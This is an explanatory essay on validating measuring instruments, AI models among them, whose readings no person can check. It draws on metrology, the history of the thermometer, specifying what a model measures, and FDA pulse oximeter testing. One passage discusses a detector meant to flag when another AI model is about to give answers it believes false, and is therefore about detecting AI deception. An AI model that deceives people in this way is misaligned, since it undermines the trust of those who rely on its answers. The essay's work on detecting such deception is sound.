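# How to validate AI measuring instruments whose readings no person can check

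## Measurement terms, and how instruments came to be trusted beyond the senses

Some artificial intelligence (AI) systems work as measuring instruments, taking in data and returning a value for a quantity. For example, a model may estimate, from a mammogram that a radiologist reads as normal, that a woman has a 4% chance of developing breast cancer within five years. Nothing the radiologist can see in the image confirms or refutes that estimate. Other systems estimate average soil moisture over the area a satellite sensor covers, or try to detect what another AI model believes. Anyone who relies on such numbers needs a way to test them that does not require a person to see the answer.

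The problem of trusting readings that people can't check with their senses is older than AI. Nobody can feel the difference between 250 and 253 degrees, yet engineers trust thermometers at those temperatures. Metrology, the science of measurement, has terms for describing what justifies this trust, and the history of the thermometer shows how people came to trust the instrument.

### The vocabulary

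The field's standard dictionary is the International Vocabulary of Metrology, which eight international organisations maintain through the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM). Its third edition, JCGM (2012), defines the measurand as the "quantity intended to be measured", which can differ from the quantity actually measured. A steel rod is slightly longer at 23 °C than at 20 °C, so if the measurand is its length at 20 °C, even a careful measurement at 23 °C is wrong until it is corrected for temperature. A good specification is detailed enough that two careful measurers would mean the same thing by it, but no specification is complete. The remaining vagueness limits how small the uncertainty of any measurement can be, and metrologists call this limit definitional uncertainty. "Five-year cancer risk" leaves much more undefined than "length at 20 °C" does.

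An error is a measured value minus a reference value. Any part of it that stays constant or varies predictably across repeated measurements is systematic, and the rest is random. The systematic part is called bias, the average difference between an instrument's readings and the true values. (Strictly, JCGM reserves the word for an estimate of that difference.) Averaging repeated readings shrinks the random part but not the bias, so if a scale reads two kilograms heavy, the average of a thousand weighings will still be about two kilograms too high.

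Measurement uncertainty is the stated spread of values that one could reasonably attribute to the measurand, given the information available. A laboratory can state it without knowing the true value, which JCGM treats as unknowable in practice. Metrologists still argue over the wording. According to JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026), one proposal was to redefine uncertainty as "doubt about the value of the measurand that remains after making a measurement". In a poll at a July 2025 webinar, two-thirds of the roughly 450 respondents liked the idea, but half wanted more justification. The committee's two working groups could not agree on defining uncertainty as a state of doubt instead of a mathematical parameter, and the old definition stayed in the draft of the next edition.

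Calibration means comparing an instrument's readings with reference values under stated conditions, so that users know how to turn a reading into a value and how far to trust that value. Machine-learning researchers use the word differently, calling a probability calibrated when it matches how often the event happens. For example, if a model is calibrated, about four in a hundred of the women it gives a 4% risk of cancer will develop it. A reference standard is the measurement or procedure whose result the tester treats as true. Ground truth is the set of reference values that developers assemble to train or test a model, and despite the name it always contains errors.

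Reference values need support too. A factory checks its thermometer against a laboratory's, and the laboratory checks its own against a national institute's. If every check in that chain is documented and has a stated uncertainty, the factory's readings are traceable to the national standard. Each check adds some uncertainty, so the factory's readings can be no more reliable than the chain of checks they depend on.

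Validation is evidence that an instrument suits a particular use. A bathroom scale is accurate enough to track a person's weight but not to measure out a drug. JCGM defines "target uncertainty" as an upper limit on uncertainty, chosen according to how the results will be used. Certification is a statement by an accountable body that the instrument suits the use. For example, the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML) runs a certification system for regulated measuring instruments, which BIPM and OIML's *World Metrology Day* (2026) describes as helping international acceptance and trade. An instrument may be certified on thin evidence, or remain uncertified even though a research group has excellent evidence that it suits the use, because no accountable body will vouch for it.

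In the third edition of ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)*, measurement does not apply to properties without magnitude, such as the colour of a paint sample. This excludes the output of many AI systems, which is a class or a label. The draft fourth edition, which went out for a vote from April to July 2026, has a new chapter on such properties, with its own terms for the calibration, traceability and uncertainty of a classification.

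### The problem of nomic measurement

Nearly all of these terms depend on a reference value, and a chain of calibrations has to start somewhere. Checking a thermometer requires the true temperature, which only a thermometer can give. The historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang, in his book *Inventing Temperature* (2004), calls this the problem of nomic measurement, "nomic" meaning that it concerns laws. NYU lecture slides on the book, also titled *Inventing Temperature*, set out the problem in four steps. Someone wants to measure a quantity X. They cannot observe X, so they infer it from something they can observe, Y, such as the height of a column of liquid. The inference needs a law, X = f(Y). But to discover or test f by experiment, they would need values of both X and Y, and they have no values of X.

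Chang's figures show that the worry is practical. Suppose mercury, alcohol and water thermometers are each marked at the freezing and boiling points of water, and the space between the marks is divided into a hundred equal parts. Side by side, they read as follows.

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

The thermometers agree at the two ends of the scale because their makers set them to, so this agreement is not evidence that they are accurate. Between the two ends, each scale is based on the assumption that its own liquid expands evenly with temperature, and at most one of these assumptions can be right.

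One response is to deny that there is any independent fact for an instrument to get right. *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement* (Tal, 2013) reviews two versions. Under operationalism, the physicist Percy Bridgman proposed to define each quantity by the operation that measures it, so length by measuring rod and length by light pulse would strictly be two different quantities. This makes every method automatically reliable. The mammogram model's risk score would be correct by definition, and no test could count against it. Ernst Mach defended a form of conventionalism, holding that there is no fact about which liquid expands most evenly until people choose a standard liquid. Tal objects to conventionalism on historical grounds, because scientists did not choose their standards merely for convenience. They did long experimental work first, and ended up with better standards than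 they started with.

### Fixed points, comparable instruments and better standards

In 1693 Edmond Halley complained that thermometer makers each kept their own standards, without reference to anyone else's. They lacked a fixed point, a phenomenon that always happens at the same temperature. NYU's companion slides, also titled *Inventing Temperature*, list candidates including melting butter, blood heat and the cellars of the Paris Observatory.

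Boiling water became a fixed point for thermometers, but the temperature at which it boils varies. Jean-André De Luc spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to drive out the dissolved air, and the purged water did not boil until 112.2 °C. In 1812 Joseph-Louis Gay-Lussac found that the vessel mattered too. Water that boiled at exactly 100 °C in metal had to get more than a degree hotter to boil in glass. Henry Cavendish solved the problem by hanging the thermometer in the steam instead of the water. Even over water hotter than 105 °C, the steam stayed within a few tenths of a degree of 100. Around 1880 John Aitken discovered that the steam point held only because ordinary air is full of dust. The fixed point was therefore a procedure that worked only under certain conditions, and for a century nobody had recorded that dust was one of them.

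Before there were thermometers, people used thermoscopes to tell that boiling happened at a constant temperature. A thermoscope is a tube without numbers whose liquid rises and falls, showing only whether one thing is hotter than another. People first trusted thermoscopes because they mostly agreed with what the hand felt, and later trusted them over the hand when the two disagreed. For example, someone who moves one hand from hot water and the other from cold into the same lukewarm bowl feels two temperatures, but a thermoscope in the bowl gives a single reading. Chang calls this pattern epistemic iteration. People trust each new standard because it mostly agrees with an older, cruder one, and then use it to correct the older one.

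Fixed points don't establish whether a thermometer is accurate between them. De Luc tested this by mixing hot and cold water in known proportions and calculating the temperature of the mixture. When the calculation gave 40, his mercury thermometer read 38.6, his alcohol thermometer 33.7 and his water thermometer 19.2, and he concluded that nature had provided mercury for making thermometers. But the test was only as reliable as his theory of heat, which assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for every degree it warms. John Dalton's theory implied that the mixtures were hotter than De Luc had calculated, and René-Just Haüy's implied that they were colder.

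Henri Victor Regnault, whose results appeared in 1847, used a more modest test that needed almost no theory. He reasoned that a type of thermometer can give true temperatures only if all thermometers of that type agree with each other. Mercury thermometers failed this test. When an air thermometer read 350 °C, a mercury thermometer made of Choisy-le-Roi crystal read 360.5 °C and one made of ordinary glass read 354 °C. Two air thermometers filled to different densities agreed to within 0.3 degrees up to about 340 °C, and Regnault decided to use only air thermometers above 100 °C.

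This demand, which Chang calls comparability, can rule an instrument out but cannot prove one right. Suppose two thermometers share a bias b and have their own random errors e₁ and e₂. At a true temperature T they read T + b + e₁ and T + b + e₂. The difference between the readings is e₁ − e₂, so comparing them cannot reveal b, however large it is. The test might also fail to decide between two types of thermometer, since each type could be consistent with itself and still disagree with the other. Something close to this happened when Regnault compared air with a different gas and found the readings almost three degrees apart by 320 °C. Critics could also object that he used mercury thermometers inside his air apparatus to measure the temperature of the air in its thin connecting tubes. Chang defends him by arguing that the tubes held little air and were never very hot, and that Regnault was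 testing the final readings, however he had arrived at them.

Regnault's air thermometers had been accepted for their consistency alone. A better check, one that did not depend on how air expands, became possible when William Thomson (later Lord Kelvin) defined temperature from thermodynamics, without reference to any particular substance. He and James Joule compared the new scale with the air thermometer in experiments. *On a Practical Constant-Volume Air Thermometer*, a paper from later in the century, credits them with establishing that Regnault's air thermometers agree in practice with the thermodynamic scale.

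### Coherentism and realism

Philosophers interpret this history differently. Coherentists, among whom Tal counts Chang and Bas van Fraassen, say that the circularity is permanent but harmless. In their view, scientists can't answer "What is temperature?" separately from "What counts as measuring it?", so they refine both answers together. Coherentists hold that trust in an instrument is justified when the assumptions behind it fit the rest of accepted theory and results agree across different instruments, environments and models. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* gives an example. An experimenter who uses a mercury thermometer to test whether things expand when heated is relying on the assumption being tested. To avoid this circularity, the experimenter can first calibrate the thermometer against a constant-volume gas thermometer, which works on another principle.

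Metrologists calculate Coordinated Universal Time, the world's time standard, after the fact as a weighted average of many atomic clocks, rather than reading it from a master clock. They give more weight to clocks that have stayed close to earlier averages. One objection is that clocks that drifted together would get high weights because of it. The encyclopedia entry makes the general point that inaccurate measurements may converge because they share a bias.

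Isaac (2019), in *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism*, accepts the loops but still thinks that we learn from successful measurement about features of the world that do not depend on our interests or choices. His main evidence is that methods resting on different theories converge. Jean Perrin worked out Avogadro's number, the number of particles in a standard amount of substance, from the jiggling of small grains in liquid. Robert Millikan got it from the charge on oil drops, where the same jiggling was a nuisance, and other physicists got it from the glow of hot bodies and the blue of the sky. Isaac also argues from precision. Early values had two or three significant figures, Millikan's had four by 1911, and by 2014 there were at least nine. He argues that scientists can redraw a category to fit an awkward case, but they cannot simply decide that repeated measurements will fall closer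 together. He infers from these successes only that the world contains stable points at certain distances from each other, not that any theory of what those points are is true. Mariam Thalos also resists the coherentist picture, arguing that certifying a quantity by measurement is in an important sense prior to theorising about it, though not always earlier in time.

Someone testing an instrument does not need to settle this dispute, because both camps give the most weight to agreement between methods that would go wrong for different reasons. Isaac's example also shows the limits of such evidence. Every method in it assumed that matter is made of particles, so, as he says, their agreement on the number could not test that assumption.

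### Learned instruments

Physics explains why the column in a mercury thermometer rises, so a tester knows to check for errors from the glass, the air pressure and the part of the stem that sticks out of the bath. Žliobaitė (2025), in *AI in Science*, describes the classical assumption that every instrument works this way, through a fixed, physically grounded mapping from what it detects to the quantity of interest. A learned instrument gets its mapping from training rather than from a physical law. Its developers choose a type of model, a set of examples and a rule for scoring mistakes, and all three choices become part of the measurement procedure, though the people who use the readings often can't see them. Žliobaitė adds that systems trained differently can measure the same quantity in systematically different ways, and that techniques for explaining a model's individual outputs may do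 little to show whether its measurements are valid.

Some of the methods that made the thermometer trustworthy therefore work better than others for AI instruments. A few cases with known answers serve as fixed points, but there is no law of expansion to predict what the instrument should read between or beyond them. Running a program twice on the same image file is a poor test of precision, because it will usually return the same number whether or not that number is accurate. A meaningful repetition has to start with a new image of the same breast. Regnault's comparability still identifies bad instruments, since retrained models that disagree cannot all be right. But models that learned from the same ground truth may also have learned the same bias, which is the b that drops out of the subtraction. Comparison with a better standard is the method that carries over best. For the mammogram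 model, that standard is whether the woman develops cancer, which can take five years to find out.

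## Stating what the instrument claims to measure

Comparing the mammogram model's scores with later diagnoses proves little unless somebody has first written down what the scores are meant to estimate. That includes whether a non-invasive tumour counts as breast cancer, whether the five years run from the scan or from the first clinic visit, and how to count a woman who dies of a heart attack in the second year. If the developers settle these questions after seeing the results, they can pick the answers that make the model look more accurate.

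Validation begins with a written claim that specifies the measurand, the population or region, the conditions of use, the decision that the reading will inform and the largest error acceptable for that decision. According to JCGM's vocabulary entry on *measurement*, the measurer should choose a target uncertainty before choosing a procedure and an instrument that can meet it. Developers of a learned instrument may be tempted to reverse this order by training a model on whatever data they have and then looking for a use.

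A claim for the mammogram model might read as follows (the numbers are invented):

> The model estimates the probability that a pathologist will confirm invasive breast cancer within five years of the scan. Women who die of other causes count as not diagnosed. The claim covers women aged 50 to 69 who have never had breast cancer and whose mammogram was taken on one of the listed machines and read as normal by a radiologist. Clinics will offer an MRI scan to women who score 3% or more. Among women who score about 3%, between 2.5% and 3.5% must be diagnosed within five years.

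The error limit applies to a group because any one woman either develops cancer or doesn't, so nobody can compare her 3% with a true value. To estimate a rate of 3% to within half a percentage point, with 95% confidence, a tester has to follow about 4,500 women given a 3% risk for five years.

### Vague measurands and definitional uncertainty

Even "diameter" can be vague, because machined parts are never perfectly round. The right diameter depends on what the part is for (JCGM, 2020). For a piston that has to fit inside a cylinder, it is the diameter of the smallest circle that encloses the piston's outline. For the cylinder, it is the diameter of the largest circle that fits inside. A factory's discharge of a pollutant could likewise mean the pollutant's concentration at the time of sampling or the total mass released over a year.

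If a claim doesn't specify exactly what an instrument measures, no later test can count decisively against it. Suppose a satellite product puts a field's soil moisture at 15% by volume, but its claim doesn't specify a depth, an area or an hour. On a dry afternoon, a probe in the top centimetre reads 12%, and another ten centimetres down reads 20%. Defenders of the product can reply that it measures something in between, while critics can cite whichever probe disagrees with it more. They could argue the same way about dawn and afternoon readings, or about one field and the whole area the sensor covers.

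This vagueness adds uncertainty that can be calculated. If every value from 12% to 20% fits the words "soil moisture" equally well, their standard deviation is the width of the range divided by √12, which is 8/3.46, or 2.3 percentage points. JCGM calls this the definitional uncertainty. A sensor with a standard deviation of 1 point would have a total uncertainty of √(2.3² + 1²), or 2.5 points. A perfect sensor would reduce that only to 2.3 points, so money spent on better hardware would be mostly wasted until somebody specified the depth.

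How much detail the claim needs depends on its use. JCGM asks for a measurand whose value is "unique for all practical purposes", given the target uncertainty. The hardness of a piece of steel is an adequate measurand if the steel is fairly uniform. Otherwise, the claim has to specify a point on it or an average over several points. At the highest precision, even small omissions matter. When laboratories compare a stainless steel mass standard with a platinum-iridium one, the two centres of gravity are at different heights, where gravity differs slightly. Ignoring this produces an error of about 3 micrograms, roughly as large as the standard uncertainty of the result. More detail also narrows the claim. A product validated at a depth of five centimetres and at dawn may be useless to a farmer who wants to know about the roots at noon.

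The training labels of a learned instrument act as a second, unwritten definition of the measurand. If the labels came from hospital records, the mammogram model learned to estimate whether a hospital will record a cancer, which also depends on who attends screening and who moves away. Users often can't see the training data, so they may have no way to notice this. Žliobaitė points out that computer scientists often lead the development of medical-image models, with clinicians contributing mainly annotations and evaluation. The clinicians who later adopt a model often don't know how it fails outside the setting where its makers validated it. Whoever writes the claim should therefore check it against how the labels were produced.

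Attributes of AI systems are harder still to specify. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) describes properties such as capability and alignment as at best partly overlapping or ill-defined, and notes that a system's behaviour can vary dramatically with context. For a detector of beliefs inside another model, "belief" could mean what the model answers when asked, what it treats as true when it acts, or some pattern in its internal activity. A model's answers might not match its actions, so the detector's developers have to state which meaning they intend, and which model version and kinds of prompt their claim covers.

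### Deriving the tolerable error from the decision

How accurate a measurement must be depends on its use. Eurachem's *Setting and using Target Uncertainty in Chemical Measurement* (2015) gives the examples of gold content, which must be measured with low uncertainty because gold is expensive, and blood glucose, where the test must be accurate enough to detect departures from healthy values. Turning such a need into a target uncertainty takes some calculation.

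Suppose action is due when a quantity falls below 90, as it might be for a patient's blood oxygen saturation in percent. The instrument reads 92, and its errors are normal (they follow a bell curve) and unbiased, with a standard deviation of 3. If nothing else is known about the patient, a formula from JCGM (2012), in its guidance on deciding whether items meet a specification, gives the chance that the true value is below 90:

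P(true value < 90) = Φ((90 − 92)/3) = Φ(−0.67) ≈ 0.25

Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below the point z standard deviations from its centre. So a reading on the safe side of the limit still leaves a one-in-four chance that action is due.

Both assumptions matter. If the instrument reads 2 units too high on average, the chance rises from 25% to 50%. Prior information can matter even more. Among healthy people whose true values average 97 with a standard deviation of 2, the chance falls to about 1 in 2,000 under Bayes' theorem (the rule for combining earlier knowledge with new evidence). On a hospital ward where true values average 88 with a standard deviation of 4, the chance for the same reading is 41%. An error limit that is safe for the first group may be dangerous for the second, so the claim has to name a population.

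One remedy is to move the threshold without changing the instrument. Metrologists call the gap between the real limit and the working threshold a guard band. JCGM describes an industrial standard whose default guard band is two standard uncertainties wide. Under that rule, only readings of 96 or more would count as safe, and with no prior information, the chance of wrongly clearing a patient would be at most 2.3%. But a patient whose true value is 94, and who needs no treatment, would get a reading below 96 about three times in four. Police use a guard band to prevent the opposite error, punishing the innocent. With a radar gun whose standard uncertainty is 2% of the reading, they would need a reading of about 107 km/h to be 99.9% sure that a driver had broken a 100 km/h limit.

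The other remedy is a better instrument, and the decision determines how much better. Suppose doctors will accept a 5% chance of missing a patient whose true value is just under 90, and a 5% chance of needlessly treating one whose true value is 95. On a bell curve, 5% lies more than 1.645 standard deviations above the centre. The working threshold must therefore be at least 1.645 standard deviations above 90 and at least 1.645 below 95, and both are possible only if

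standard deviation ≤ (95 − 90)/(2 × 1.645) ≈ 1.5

The threshold is then 92.5. An instrument with a standard deviation of 3 has twice the standard deviation this decision allows. Averaging four readings would halve the random error, but only if their errors were independent.

Bias and random error need separate limits because averaging can't reduce bias. Clinical laboratories often combine the two into a single "total allowable error", but *Evaluation of Analytical Performance Specifications for Clinical Laboratory Tests* (2026) describes the relationship between that figure and the misclassification of results as unclear. Tests with the same total error can misclassify results at very different rates. A common formula adds the bias to 1.65 standard deviations, so an unbiased test with a standard deviation of 3 and a test that reads 3.3 too high with a standard deviation of 1 both have a total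 of 4.95. For a patient whose true value is 88, the unbiased test gives a falsely reassuring reading of 90 or more 25% of the time, and the biased test does so 90% of the time.

Ideally, error limits would come from studies of how patients fare when their tests are more or less accurate. Panteghini (2025), in *Moving to practice with the application of Milan model 1b-based analytical performance*, reports that experts now consider such studies very difficult and costly. Laboratories instead calculate how test errors change the classification of patients, as in the example above. Someone still has to decide what misclassification rate is acceptable, which depends on how common the disease is and what happens to patients after the test. A metrologist can calculate the consequences of a 5% miss rate but has no special authority to decide that it is acceptable.

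The error limit also determines how accurate the test has to be. JCGM cites a rule from legal metrology that the test's expanded uncertainty (twice its standard uncertainty) may be at most a third of the largest error permitted in the instrument. If the instrument may be wrong by up to 3 units, the tester has to determine its error to within about 1 unit. Many of the quantities that AI systems report have no reference standard accurate enough for this.

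### Why nobody can observe the quantity

The measurand, the quantity an instrument is meant to measure, often can't be observed directly. JCGM notes that nobody directly observes even the length of a steel block, only the reading of a micrometer closed on its ends. A tester needs some other way to learn about the quantity, and whatever makes that difficult determines which tests are possible.

| Why nobody can observe it | Example | Evidence open to the tester | Strongest claim it supports |
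|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring it now is costly or harmful | Pressure at which a can bursts; a tumour that only a biopsy confirms | Direct comparison on a sample of cases | Errors stay within stated limits for cases like those sampled |
| People can measure it only at another scale | Average soil moisture over a satellite footprint | Many small measurements, combined by a sampling plan | Readings agree with the combined estimate, within the uncertainty of both |
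| It becomes known only later | Cancer within five years | Follow-up, or old data with known outcomes | Past readings matched later outcomes in groups like these |
| Every available instrument is imperfect | An infection for which every test makes mistakes | Comparison of several instruments | Error rates have estimated values, if assumptions about how the instruments' errors are related hold |
| No independent means exists | A belief held inside another AI model | Stability, known answers in similar cases, success at predicting observable events | The output is repeatable and predicts those events |

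Even the easiest row involves an inference. In one of JCGM's examples, a tester bursts a soft-drink can and finds a strength of 509.7 kPa, with a standard uncertainty of 8.6 kPa, against a requirement of at least 490 kPa. The can had a 99% chance of meeting the requirement, but the test destroyed it. The evidence about any can that reaches a shop therefore comes from its resemblance to the cans that testers burst. A biopsy raises the same problem in a worse form, because doctors choose whom to biopsy and usually choose patients who already look ill.

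Some quantities belong in more than one row. For soil moisture over a footprint, a tester has to deal with both the problem of scale and imperfect probes in the ground. A quantity may also move to another row when somebody invents a new method. A tester shouldn't swap the measurand for one that is easier to check. Testing the mammogram model on tumours that are already present gives an answer in weeks, but a good result would support using the model to find tumours, not to estimate five-year risk.

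### Are readings with no independent check measurements?

Whether the table's bottom row contains measurements is debatable. Mari's *Measurement*, an encyclopedia entry on the theory of measurement, says that the measurer must compare the object, directly or indirectly, with standards that embody the scale, so a calculation alone is not enough. This comparison makes results depend on the object instead of on whoever produced them, and lets them mean the same thing to different people. A belief detector does more than calculate, because it takes in real data about a model, but nobody has a standard belief of strength 0.8 to compare the model's belief with. On this view, its output is an index, a number that follows from a stated rule, like a consumer confidence score.

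JCGM's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023) allows a measurement to be essentially computational and its object to be virtual, which seems to admit an AI model. But it also requires that the process use a measurement standard at some point, so that the estimate is traceable to a unit.

A better argument for keeping the word "measurement" is that being unable to check an individual reading doesn't prove that the quantity is unmeasurable. *The Logic of Measurement* (Thalos, 2023) distinguishes showing that a quantity is measurable on some scale from showing that a particular reading is accurate. The early history of the thermometer supports this distinction, since people had reason to think that temperature came in degrees long before they could verify a particular value. But the detector's developers would still have to show that beliefs can be placed on a scale.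 If they can only sort beliefs into kinds, as one might sort flavours into chicken and onion, numbering the kinds doesn't create a scale. They would need some operation showing that a belief scored 0.8 is stronger than one scored 0.4, and another showing that it is twice as strong.

Calling the output an index can shield a bad instrument from criticism, because an index is correct as long as the program follows its rule. People may still act on its numbers as if they were measurements. "Prediction" is a better label where it fits, because a prediction can turn out to be wrong. It fits the output of the mammogram model, which forecasts an event that doctors will eventually see, but not a statement about what another model believes now.

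The most defensible course is to call an uncheckable reading an index and make separate, testable predictions from it. If a high score is supposed to mean that a model is about to give an answer it believes to be false, testers can ask questions whose answers they know and count how often false answers follow high scores. If the score predicts false answers well, testers can justifiably use it as a warning of them. But this would not show that the model believed those answers were false, because a model that was simply mistaken could produce the same results.

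## Testing against a true value that the tester sets or measures

The strongest evidence about an instrument comes from cases where the tester knows the right answer. Sometimes the tester can measure the quantity with a more accurate method that is too slow or invasive for everyday use, or set the quantity directly, for example by releasing a known amount of gas, and then check whether the instrument's reading matches.

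### Pulse oximeters

A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger and shines light through it to estimate blood oxygen saturation, the percentage of the haemoglobin in a patient's arteries that is carrying oxygen. Nobody can judge that percentage accurately by looking at the patient, but a laboratory can measure it in a sample of arterial blood. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends testing oximeters against this laboratory measurement in its draft guidance, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025).

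A pulse oximeter's clip uses red and infrared light. Haemoglobin carrying oxygen absorbs more of the infrared and lets more of the red through, and haemoglobin without oxygen does the opposite. The device compares the signal at different points in each heartbeat, which should cancel out anything that doesn't pulse, including skin pigment. According to FDA's *Performance Evaluation of Pulse Oximeters Taking into Consideration Skin Pigmentation* (2024), the cancellation appears to be incomplete. The device converts the resulting ratio to a percentage using a curve that its manufacturer fitted to data from volunteers. An oximeter resembles a learned instrument in that a curve fitted to one group of people may be wrong for another.

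The test is called a controlled desaturation study. Fong, Lipnick and colleagues (2025), in *Open Access Dataset and Common Data Model for Pulse Oximeter Performance Data*, describe how a laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco runs one:

1. Staff measure a healthy volunteer's skin colour and place a thin tube in the artery at the wrist.
2. They put the oximeters on the volunteer's fingers and shield them from each other and from the light in the room.
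3. The volunteer breathes a mixture of air, nitrogen and carbon dioxide. Staff adjust it until the saturation settles at a chosen level between 70% and 100%.
4. Staff draw blood and record what each oximeter reads at that moment, without knowing the blood result.
5. A CO-oximeter, a laboratory analyser that measures haemoglobin in the blood itself, gives the reference value.

The testers repeat the last three steps at other saturation levels. Hospital records are a poor substitute for this procedure, partly because the blood sample and the oximeter reading may have been taken at different times. Patients also rarely stay at low saturations for long, because doctors treat them. In one large study of intensive care patients, only 95 of 5,656 blood samples had a saturation below 88%.

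The FDA recommends testing at least 150 healthy adults and collecting at least 3,000 pairs of readings, spread over the range from 70% to 100%. Testers sort the volunteers into three groups by skin tone, using a ten-step chart, and each group must make up at least a quarter of the total. Volunteers whose data the manufacturer used to fit the device's curve can't take part, for the same reason that developers shouldn't test a model on its training data. The analysis has to account for everyone who enrolled, so a manufacturer can't drop people for whom its device performed badly.

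A device passes if it meets three criteria:

- Its root-mean-square error is below 3 percentage points. To calculate this, testers square the difference between each reading and its blood value, average the squares and take the square root.
- The average error differs between any two skin-tone groups by less than 3.5 points at saturations from 70% to 85%, and by less than 1.5 points above 85%.
- The same limits hold when testers measure skin colour at the sensor with an instrument and compare people 100 points apart on its scale, which is roughly the whole range of human skin.

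The group comparisons matter because an overall error can hide a difference between groups. Suppose testers compare two equal-sized groups at saturations above 85%, ignoring sampling error.

| | Lighter skin | Darker skin | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Standard deviation | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Root-mean-square error | 2.1 | 3.2 | 2.7 |

The overall error of 2.7 passes, but the biases differ by 2.0 points, so the device fails. If doctors act on any reading below 90%, then among patients whose true saturation is 88%, the device would read too high to prompt action for about 23% of those with lighter skin and 60% of those with darker skin.

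Under the FDA's 2013 guidance, this device could have passed easily. The agency then asked for at least ten volunteers, including at least two with dark skin, or 15% of the group if that was more. If 15% of the readings come from the darker-skinned group, the overall error in the example falls to 2.3.

The blood analyser also makes errors, and under legal metrology's one-third rule it must be accurate to within about 1 point. Its errors matter less when testers compare groups. If the analyser reads half a point high for everyone, that bias cancels when testers subtract one group's average error from another's.

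The new criteria are also stricter than they look, because the FDA wants 95% confidence that a device meets each one. Suppose people's individual biases vary around their group's average with a standard deviation of 1.5 points (an invented figure). With 50 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference between two groups is about 0.6 points, so the measured difference must be below 0.9 to show that the true one is below 1.5. With eight people in each group, the margin is almost 1.5, so the measured difference must be almost zero.

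This probably explains part of the result in *Pulse oximeter performance and skin pigment* (2025). Researchers tested 34 oximeters and found that 22 met the FDA's 2013 criterion, but only one met the criteria they expected from the new guidance. The groups of volunteers were as small as 24 people, and more devices passed when the groups were larger. Eighteen devices could pass or fail depending on which volunteers the researchers included. Only 11 of the 34 read higher on darker skin across the whole range of saturations.

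The FDA had not finalised the guidance by October 2026. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finishing it is among the agency's second-tier priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. Even the final version will only be a recommendation, and manufacturers may use another method if they can justify it.

### Why warm, healthy fingers flatter the device

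The volunteers in these studies differ from the patients who most need an oximeter. Manufacturers commonly warm the volunteers' hands or arms, according to a commentary by Michael Lipnick and colleagues, reproduced in Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines*. Warmth increases blood flow and gives the oximeter a stronger signal than it would get from a sick patient with cold fingers. The FDA's draft asks manufacturers to report how strong the pulse signal was, but doesn't tell them to stop warming people.

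In *Thermal intervention improves pulse oximetry accuracy in critically ill patients*, Karlsson, Olsson Lindstrand and colleagues (2026) put a heating pad on the forearms of 46 intensive care patients with poor blood flow in their fingers. Before warming, the oximeter read 4.1 points too high on average, and fifteen minutes later its average error was zero. The true effect may be smaller, because nearly every patient's reading before warming was at or close to 100%, the highest an oximeter can show, and the study had no comparison group of unwarmed patients.

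Warming hands could also hide the difference between skin tones, so a manufacturer that tests only warm hands may find no bias in a device that misreads people with dark skin when their hands are cold. *Low Perfusion and Missed Diagnosis of Hypoxemia by Pulse Oximetry* reports that when blood flow was poor, oximeters read between 92% and 96% in some people whose true saturation was below 88%. This happened in 1.1% of cases for people with light skin, 8.2% for medium skin and 21.1% for dark skin.

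Hospital studies have found a more complicated pattern. *Evaluating Pulse Oximeter Bias Across a Range of Skin Pigment* (American College of Cardiology, 2025) describes an intensive care unit in San Francisco where oximeters often read too low, though less so on darker skin. In *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026) tested five cheap home oximeters on 903 intensive care patients in England, and all five tended to read too high at low saturations and too low at high ones. A device's average bias therefore depends on how ill the patients are, and its average over the whole range of saturations is a poor guide to its error on patients in danger.

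Martin and colleagues also found that small differences in bias can accompany large differences in missed diagnoses. On average, the five devices read only 0.6 to 1.5 points higher on darker skin than on lighter skin. But when the true saturation was 92% or less, the share of readings above 94% ranged across devices from 1.2% to 26.9% for lighter-skinned patients and from 7.6% to 62.2% for darker-skinned patients. A device could therefore meet a limit of 1.5 points and still miss far more cases in one group than in the other. Ideally, the limit would be based on how many misses doctors can tolerate. According to Lipnick and colleagues, the FDA's limits rest largely on assumptions and on preliminary data from one or two oximeters.

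The commentary also criticizes the draft recommendations for requiring only half of the darkest group to have skin that is dark by instrument as well as by eye, so a study could comply with only 12.5% of its volunteers in that category. It questions whether every device needs 150 volunteers, since few laboratories can run studies that large and a more consistent device needs fewer people. It still calls the draft a significant improvement. Testing on patients would be more realistic, but few have oxygen that is both low and stable, and no ethics committee would let a researcher lower it in someone critically ill. The best available compromise is probably to test healthy volunteers with cool hands as well as warm ones, and then check a sample of patients.

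### Phantoms and digital reference objects

Testers can't create a tumour or a leaking blood vessel in a volunteer, but they can build a phantom, an object with known contents that stands in for a patient in a scanner. American clinics long checked mammography machines with an acrylic block containing 16 test objects in decreasing sizes: six fibres, five groups of specks and five lumps. The machine passed if staff could see at least four fibres, three speck groups and three lumps.

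The objects in this test are always in the same places, so someone who knows where the fourth fibre should be may "see" it in a blurred image. A Dutch phantom called CDMAM avoids this problem with a grid of cells, each with a gold disc in the centre and a matching one in a corner. The viewer has to say which corner. A viewer who guesses will be right about a quarter of the time, so testers can tell whether viewers are really detecting the discs. They can score a computer program in the same way.

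A digital reference object is an artificial image file calculated from values the tester chose. Researchers have made them for a type of MRI scan in which software estimates how fast a dye leaks from blood vessels into tissue. Nobody can observe that rate in a patient, but a tester can choose a rate, calculate the images it would produce, add noise and check whether the software recovers the chosen rate. Because no scanner is involved, any error must come from the software or the artificial images.

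Success is harder to interpret. If the tester calculates the images with the same equation that the software uses to read them, a perfect score shows only that the software solves the equation correctly, and real tissue may not follow that equation. De Luc's test of thermometers with mixtures of hot and cold water had the same weakness.

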